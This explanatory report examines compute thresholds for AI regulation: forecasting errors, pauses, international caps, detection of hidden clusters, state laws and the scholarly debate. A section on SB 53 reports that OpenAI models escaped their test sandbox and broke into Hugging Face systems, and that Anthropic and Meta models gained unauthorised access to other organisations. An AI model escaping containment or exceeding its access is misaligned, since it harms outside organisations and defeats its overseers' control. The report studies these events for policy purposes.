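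Forecasts can also count the same gain twice. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on benchmarks already include some of the benefit of RL and longer reasoning, so adding unhobbling to them would exaggerate the total. *Situational Awareness* mostly avoids this by using estimates for base models. It also reports that the cost of scoring 50% on a maths test fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years, but warns that this figure covers only inference.

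The effect of a tenfold increase in compute also depends on the starting scale. Suppose each tenfold increase cuts the avoidable part of a model's loss by 30%. The avoidable loss then falls from 1.00 to 0.70, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24, so the first increase lowers it by 0.30 and the fourth by only 0.10. The fourth isn't necessarily worth less, because a small fall in loss may reflect a large gain in understanding, but a forecaster can't assume that the next five orders of magnitude will bring the same gain as the last five.

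Each order of magnitude of compute can also run into a new obstacle. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text, or 150 trillion tokens. Aschenbrenner noted that Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet, has only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the text helps for a while, but the gains almost vanish by 16 repetitions. Aschenbrenner therefore saw a real chance that progress would stall, but guessed that synthetic data and RL would prevent that. OpenAI's falling pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that this guess was right.

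### How a small error becomes a large one

If algorithmic efficiency improves between twofold and eightfold a year, the total gain after five years is between 32-fold (2^5) and about 33,000-fold (8^5). Compounding turns a fourfold difference in the annual rate into a roughly thousandfold difference in the total.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Gain after five years | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute, if training compute grows fivefold a year | The same, if training compute is fixed |
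|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 4-fold | 1,024 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 8-fold | 32,768 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The error in the date is much smaller than the error in the total. While compute grows quickly, the low and high rates of algorithmic progress give dates for a thousandfold gain that are only about a year apart. If a cap holds compute fixed, the whole gain has to come from algorithms, and the two dates are almost seven years apart. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore makes forecast dates much less certain with a cap than without one.

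These figures assume that the rate is constant but unknown. If it varied at random from year to year, fast and slow years would partly cancel out and the range after five years would be narrower. Most of the disagreement between published estimates reflects uncertainty about the average rate rather than yearly variation, because researchers who use different methods get different averages for the same years.

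### Would progress stop without more chips?

People who expect AI progress to stop when power or chips run short make the opposite inference. They assume that better methods either stop coming or don't help without more compute, and that companies already use nearly all their chips on their largest training runs.

The second assumption is wrong. A 90-day run that used 20% of a company's chips, roughly the estimate for OpenAI, could become ten times larger without new chips if the company used all its chips for 180 days. The company would have to stop serving customers and running experiments during that time.

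The first assumption is harder to test. In most simulations from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, software contributes more than training compute to progress towards human-level AI. The model also treats chips for experiments as a bottleneck, and in some simulations rapid self-improvement stalls until more compute is available. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

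A limit on chips would almost certainly slow progress, but nobody can say by how much. A milder version of this prediction has already failed. In 2025 Epoch AI suggested that limits on RL compute could soon slow the exceptional growth in capabilities, but the highest score on its index rose 7 points in the first half of 2026, about the same pace as before.

### Why six weeks can cost two or three days

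On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

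The estimate comes from a later version of the AI Futures Model, in which "software efficiency" is another name for the compute-equivalent gain. Two relationships drive the model:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput depends on how quickly people and AI can write code and on how many chips are free to run it. The constant β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 1, a company whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. An increase in effective compute produces AI with better coding skills and taste, which increases research effort and speeds up further improvements.

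A pause in pretraining delays only one input to this loop, and only once. Anthropic's existing models can still do research, its engineers can still improve them with RL, and the chips set aside for the run can be used for experiments. The delayed run will also start with better methods. If training efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research raises it by about 13%.

Measures that act on the loop itself have larger effects in the same model.

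| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

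Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The last estimate is a rough one from Dean and Larsen. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's model to superintelligence and estimates a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The delays are longer than the waits because the rule applies to one model after another, but they are limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

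These estimates are not independent checks on one another, and the model's record is mixed. According to Lifland and colleagues, less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a similar model. In that model, just slowing how fast AI learns to judge whether good test results reflect real improvements moved the date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

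Lifland's estimate of a two- or three-day difference can be this precise despite a 20-month swing because it compares two runs of one model, with and without the pause. An error that shifts both dates equally doesn't affect the estimate, but an error about how much AI research depends on new pretrained models would. If most progress in 2027 has to come from larger base models, a six-week delay could push the forecast date back by much closer to six weeks.

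The estimate also covers only one of the delay's effects. Amodei's main reasons for the delay were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Anthropic's staff get six more weeks for that work however little the delay slows capabilities. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would directly reduce capabilities research.

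### Caps in proposed international agreements

Governments could go further and ban training runs above a fixed size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set compute limits. The strictest of the four comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

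| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensing above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensing above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

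The bans differ by a factor of 1,000 because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger starts. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is less than a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 in 2024. It makes sense only if new models well below today's frontier could become dangerous with better methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs, while keeping current, safe applications available. Their separate limit for post-training reflects how much capability reinforcement learning can add to an existing model. At 35% utilization, 16 H100s would take three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost six years to reach 10^24, so monitoring would begin far below the ban.

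A limit of 10^27 FLOP is twice the largest known training run. Setting it there assumes that licensing can manage the risks of every model built so far and that unacceptable risks begin with larger models. *A Narrow Path* also limits speed, and if that limit applies to training, it is much stricter than the limit on total compute. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s and 35% utilization would do about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so it would need nine years to reach 10^27. At Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s, it would take 11 months.

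The survey lists the 10^25 limit as a ban, although Al Ramiah and colleagues give it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. They chose compute because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss risks nobody has thought of. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly, using broad capability tests. For example, if a new model matched an older one's scores with a third of the FLOP, the panel could cut the limit to about 3.3 × 10^24. This would tie the limit to capability, but the panel could react only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

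Without revision, all these limits would loosen. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a 10^24 FLOP run would match today's 10^26 FLOP run after about four years, and a 10^25 FLOP run would do so after about two. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest limiting how companies divide their compute instead. One version would require at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, and the government would adjust the shares according to measured capabilities. Regulators wouldn't have to guess how many FLOP are dangerous, but the amount of compute in the remaining 5% would grow as companies bought more chips.

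Any limit that works also builds up potential for rapid progress after it ends, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If a cap on training runs lasted two years while computing capacity at the largest sites kept growing 3.3-fold a year, companies could start runs about 11 times larger on the day it ended, using methods that had improved over those two years. They reply that the benefit of the extra time may still outweigh the harm from faster progress, and that governments might lift the limit gradually or never.

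### Clusters too small to find

An international cap works only if governments can find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws roughly 10 MW and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the study they rely on, software analysing satellite images identified every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that. The times in the table assume 35% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

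| H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 11 months | 9 years | 92 years |

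A 10^24 FLOP ban is very hard to enforce against someone who already has hidden chips, because a cluster in a shipping container could break it within a year. A 10^26 FLOP run is much harder to hide. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their 10 MW figure rests on a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may do better.

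McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's training totals made this problem seem more urgent. backslashN worried about what it meant for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and forcing companies to be more open. It would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN argued that if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may already be dangerous or may soon become so.

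Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. On these guesses, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 11 months today, but only about a month if efficiency tripled each year for two more years. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

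Koopmanschap and Barten reply more hopefully that governments can track new chips from the factory, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Hidden clusters would then have to rely on chips bought before the agreement. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. A fixed stock of hidden chips would still become more useful as methods improved, especially if an agreement required companies to publish those methods.

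## Legal thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP: what they catch and miss

The international caps are still proposals. The thresholds governments have adopted are much milder. A developer who crosses one can still train the model, but has to test it, publish safety plans or report accidents.

| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Revenue test | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission presumes that the model belongs in the highest-risk class, though the developer can argue otherwise | None | European Commission |
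| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents; large developers have further duties | Over $500 million a year for the further duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
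| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a safety framework and report incidents | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Legislature |

To rebut the EU's presumption, the developer has to show that something specific about the model makes it less dangerous than would be expected from its compute. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

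SB 53 has two tiers. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular risk assessments. According to LexBlog, the $500 million revenue threshold for the second tier includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a big company can't avoid that tier by training its models in a small subsidiary.

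New York's legislators originally used spending on compute to decide which companies counted as large, then switched to California's revenue figure. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes as inspired by SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

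California's figure is harder to change than the EU's. An early version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, but legislators removed that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology must now review the definitions every year and recommend changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but the legislature can ignore its recommendations. Even the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which praises the law's limited scope, says its definition of a frontier model could be improved.

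The US order's biological threshold was a thousand times lower than its general one because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences can be small and still help someone design a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one, and no other threshold in the table would catch it.

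### How many models cross each line

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models from 12 developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals).

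The 10^25 forecast looks reasonable. Developers released about 13 models above 10^25 FLOP a year between GPT-4 and mid-2025. After that, they would need to average only about 21 a year to reach the forecast's low end of 103, but nearly 80 a year to reach its high end of 306.

The 10^26 forecast looks less secure. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but public evidence clearly supports only a few. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. One Epoch AI estimate puts GPT-4.5 above the threshold, and another puts it below. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Anthropic now says it kept most of its 2026 models under 10^26. If other developers did the same, the final count is more likely to be near 45 than 148, and could be lower.

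But the count could rise quickly in the two years left. A developer whose largest run is 4 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in about seven months if its runs grew fivefold a year, the recent average for frontier models. Orrick also expects SB 53 to cover more developers as chips improve and investment continues.

Counts near a threshold are unreliable because even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of three. If several companies' models have estimates of around 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one new fact about how those companies train could move all the estimates across the threshold.

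Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast for that group was steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a regulator who set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have to know the size of that run. If a company had secretly done a run of 10^27 FLOP and the largest known run was 5 × 10^26, the regulator would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 instead of 10^26.

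### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish's statement of 4 December 2026 is the most useful recent evidence about which models exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said people outside Anthropic generally overestimate how much compute it uses to train Claude. According to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 FLOP, and some took far fewer.

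McCandlish didn't name the models. Anthropic sells small, cheap models as well as its most capable ones, so "most" could include several that nobody expected to be near 10^26. A company that released five small models and four large ones in a year could truthfully say that most were below the line even if three of the large ones were above it. The remark about frontier models rules out only that all the leading ones were above the line.

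The total also depends on what is counted. It includes RL, according to the clarification that backslashN relayed, but it's unclear whether it includes compute for synthetic data and distillation. If Anthropic trained a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then used it to train a student with 5 × 10^25, the student would be below 10^26 only if the teacher's training didn't count. The statement doesn't show that Anthropic did this, but a reader can't tell how much of the low figure comes from better methods and how much from work on other models.

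SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report applies only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. So a developer could release one of the world's most capable models without a report if training it took 9 × 10^25 operations, though that model would be far over the EU's threshold of 10^25. A developer's status under SB 53 depends on whether it has trained any model above 10^26. The word "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one, but doesn't prove it.

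McCandlish concluded that compute is a worse guide to the pace of frontier progress than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up further as AI does more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers compute an important input, but wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they accelerate AI research, as well as the size of individual runs.

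### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but it didn't require OpenAI to report the incident to the state.

An incident has to meet two conditions before a developer must report it. It has to involve a frontier model, which means one above 10^26 operations, and it has to be one of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

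- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

According to LexBlog, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will, in one of several listed ways, contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

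State officials cited the second condition. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was referring to the incident's seriousness, not to compute. The office later said that SB 53 isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the reportable harms as death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. No public account of the incident describes such harm.

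The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It excludes only deception that the developer designed the evaluation to bring out, so a test of hacking ability doesn't obviously qualify for the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly and goes further than the officials, reporting that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. Even without the exclusion, anyone using this category would have to show that the models' behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the state evidently didn't think it did.

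McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because of the first condition, their reliance on the 10^26 threshold. That could be true, because OpenAI's models might also be below 10^26 if it trains as efficiently as Anthropic. But OpenAI keeps its training totals secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' figures.

The definition of an incident was enough to exclude this one, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to report it even if California had used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in July. The compute threshold may have excluded it as well. If the models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, broadening the definition alone wouldn't have required a report. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those.

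OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to change the second condition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This rule would probably have covered the July incident if the models counted as frontier models.

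The state's own proposals are broader. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations in California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, include expanding incident reporting, requiring independent tests throughout training and deployment, and setting baseline standards for all AI companies. Expanding incident reporting would address the narrow definition of an incident. Baseline standards could address models below the compute threshold, if "all" includes companies that have never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

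State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. But SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it added a requirement that training cost over $100 million. If McCandlish's explanation is right, SB 1047 might have missed the models too.

SB 53 is also hard to enforce because developers keep their training compute secret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. An outsider who doesn't know which models are above 10^26 FLOP can't tell whether a missing transparency report violates the law or was never required.

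### Two different frontiers

Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed regulating large developers' models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk.

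Sacks objected a week earlier, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation. He argued that a 10^25 threshold would bring less capable systems under rules meant for the most advanced ones. EconoTimes reports that he also expected the costs to burden smaller firms and independent developers most, because large companies can absorb them more easily.

The two sides disagree about where the frontier is as well as about where the threshold should be.

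| Figure for the frontier | Where it comes from | Distance above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10^27 FLOP | Sacks | 100 times |
| About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run | 50 times |
| Under 10^26 FLOP | McCandlish, for some frontier Claude models | Less than 10 times |

Sacks's figure is close to what the trend predicts. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at fivefold growth a year the largest run would have reached 10^27 FLOP about five months later. A company may have done such a run in secret. McCandlish was describing what one company needed to build frontier models, which was less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. Both could be right if another company trains much larger models or trains them less efficiently.

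The ratio of 100 doesn't show that models near 10^25 FLOP are weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, almost exactly the proposed threshold, and scores about 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 scores 147 and GPT-5 scores 150, so a 2026 model near the threshold is roughly as capable as the best models of mid-2025, though well behind Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5. Sacks is right that the lower threshold would cover models behind the frontier, but some of them are more capable than any model that existed when California legislators were drafting SB 53 in early 2025.

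### Who would bear the cost of a lower threshold

Sacks's claim about small firms depends on how legislators combine the compute threshold with the revenue test. The table compares SB 53 with two ways of lowering its threshold. "Basic" means transparency and incident reports, and "full" adds the duties of large developers.

| Developer's largest model and yearly revenue | SB 53 now | 10^25 for everyone | 10^25 for large developers, 10^26 for others |
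|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million | None | Basic | None |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion | None | Full | Full |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion | Full | Full | Full |

Anthropic's proposal matches the last column. It would add duties only for companies with large revenues, so Sacks's objection fails against it, at least if the law defines "large" roughly as California does. The objection is stronger if legislators replace 10^26 with 10^25 and leave the rest of SB 53 unchanged, because a small company with a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would then have duties for the first time.

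SB 53's revenue test of $500 million applies only to the second tier, so it doesn't exempt small companies from the first. This is easy to overlook because people often describe SB 53 as a law for rich companies. The Assembly's background paper, for example, says that the law applies to developers with revenues above $500 million.

Complying with the first tier costs little compared with training. At 35% utilization, 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours, which costs $16 million at $2 an hour. Final training runs accounted for only about 10 to 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, so a company that trains such a model probably spends $70 million to $160 million on R&D compute in total and can afford to write a transparency report. An independent developer who fine-tunes someone else's model wouldn't normally have to write even that, because SB 53 defines a frontier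 developer by the compute that the developer itself used.

Stricter rules would cost more. OpenAI said its new safeguards for training and evaluation had needed substantial engineering work and delayed its research, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. If California required the same safeguards from everyone above 10^25 FLOP, Sacks would have a much better case. Mowshowitz expects AB 1's significant restrictions to affect only frontier labs.

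The revenue test matters more at 10^25 than at 10^26 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run costs about $160 million on the same assumptions, which rules out most small companies. A 10^25 FLOP run costs a tenth as much, so many more start-ups and research groups could afford one, and revenue would be the main thing distinguishing them from the largest developers.

But revenue is also a proxy, because it measures how much a company sells rather than what its model can do. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and have only the basic duties. So could a company in its first year of rapid growth, because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue. In the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose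 a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

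## Compute as a first filter for risk: the arguments for and against

Compute measures one input to a model, but regulators want to find the models that could do great harm. A measure of capability would be closer to that goal, though it would still leave out who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well other people can defend themselves.

### Why capability isn't harm

Suppose that 1,000 people try to commit fraud with the help of an AI model. With the model's full help, 40% of them would succeed, but the developer runs it on its own servers and blocks 99% of the attempts. Only ten people get help, and four succeed. Another 1,000 people use a weaker model that gives them a 20% chance of success. They have downloaded it and removed its safeguards, so 200 succeed. The weaker model leads to 50 times as many successful frauds. If banks then learned to stop nine in ten of these,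 the number would fall from 200 to 20 without any change in the model.

Some capabilities also help defenders. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to hackers and to the companies that fix the flaws. Heim and Koessler add that greater capability can raise or lower risk. People rely on a better model for more important work, so its mistakes matter more, but it makes fewer of them. In 2024 they thought nobody had the data to tell which effect was larger.

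*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the example of two models that a compute threshold treats alike because they were trained with the same number of FLOP, although only one has had safety training.

Two models could also be more dangerous together than either is alone. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. They also point out that a model can cause widespread damage without any catastrophic ability of its own. If businesses everywhere use the same model and attackers find a way to trick it, systems across the economy could fail at once.

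### Biological models

Specialised biological models are the clearest example of models that may be dangerous even though they use little compute. Heim and Koessler report that tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures generally need about a hundredth as much training compute as general-purpose models. The quality of their training data matters much more.

The revoked US order's separate biological threshold of 10^23 operations was too broad in one way and too narrow in another. According to Hooker, by mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold and many others were within a factor of ten, although they didn't seem clearly riskier than earlier models. The threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping that data below half of the total. Meta's science model Galactica-120B could work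 with biological sequences but probably fell outside the definition.

Biological models have become more capable since then. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. Training it on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22% of the EU's threshold and 2% of California's. Later that year, researchers at the institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

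Those viruses can't infect people, and Evo 2's developers did not train it on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The work also required skilled biologists and a laboratory. The work is therefore weak evidence that such a model could help an amateur start an epidemic, but good evidence that a model far below the general thresholds can do advanced biological design. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology at all, because researchers know little about how these models improve with compute and because a low threshold would cover a great many laboratories.

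### The case for a compute filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they defend it as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and cloud companies can check it. An early estimate lets the developer put strong security in place before there are any weights to steal.

Their main principle is that a cruder measure should trigger cheaper and more reversible duties. Crossing a compute threshold might require a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and protect its weights. The test results would then determine which further safeguards the model needs, and the developer could drop precautions that proved unnecessary. Most AI law, including the rules on discrimination, copyright and liability, shouldn't depend on compute.

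Regulators in other fields already use simple measures as a first filter for risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it does a full ecological risk assessment. The EU requires online platforms to assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that if regulators dropped compute thresholds and measured danger directly, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups couldn't. Most of the tests would be wasted on models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

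Some assumptions behind this defence no longer always hold. The publication Transformer wrote that the frontier language models had always been those trained with the most compute, which stopped being true when OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute because later training usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. But for Cursor's recent models, later training has used more compute than pretraining.

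They also expected that better post-training wouldn't let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. That prediction has held up better. OpenAI's o3 overtook GPT-4.5, which took between 2 and 13 times as much compute as o3's likely base model. Heim and Koessler had suggested that regulators set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for such improvements, which would have covered most of this range.

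### Hooker's critique

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years.

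Comparing parameters exaggerates the problem for a compute threshold. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B still performs better with about a fifth of the compute, which is a much smaller problem for the threshold.

Hooker's second argument is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, but success at particular tasks often changes irregularly with scale, and many of the laws are based on fewer than 100 models. There are exceptions, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. But governments want to know when a dangerous ability will appear in models much larger than today's, and that kind of prediction is the least reliable.

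Hooker objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as a threshold. Larger models are known to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects appear far below either threshold, so they don't justify either one. When Hooker was writing, no deployed model was known to exceed the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it directed scarce government experts towards hypothetical future models while existing ones were already causing harm.

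Fixed compute thresholds are difficult to set because the amount of compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps changing. Hooker makes a less convincing argument, that fixed thresholds suit stable, bell-shaped distributions such as birth weight, whereas the distribution of compute is highly skewed. Skew alone doesn't make a threshold unreliable. If a few models used a thousand times as much compute as the rest, it would be easy to set a threshold between the two groups.

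### Where the two sides disagree

Heim and Koessler accuse Hooker of misrepresenting the purpose of compute thresholds, but all three agree that compute is a crude proxy, that regulators should update thresholds, and that compute alone shouldn't determine how a model is treated.

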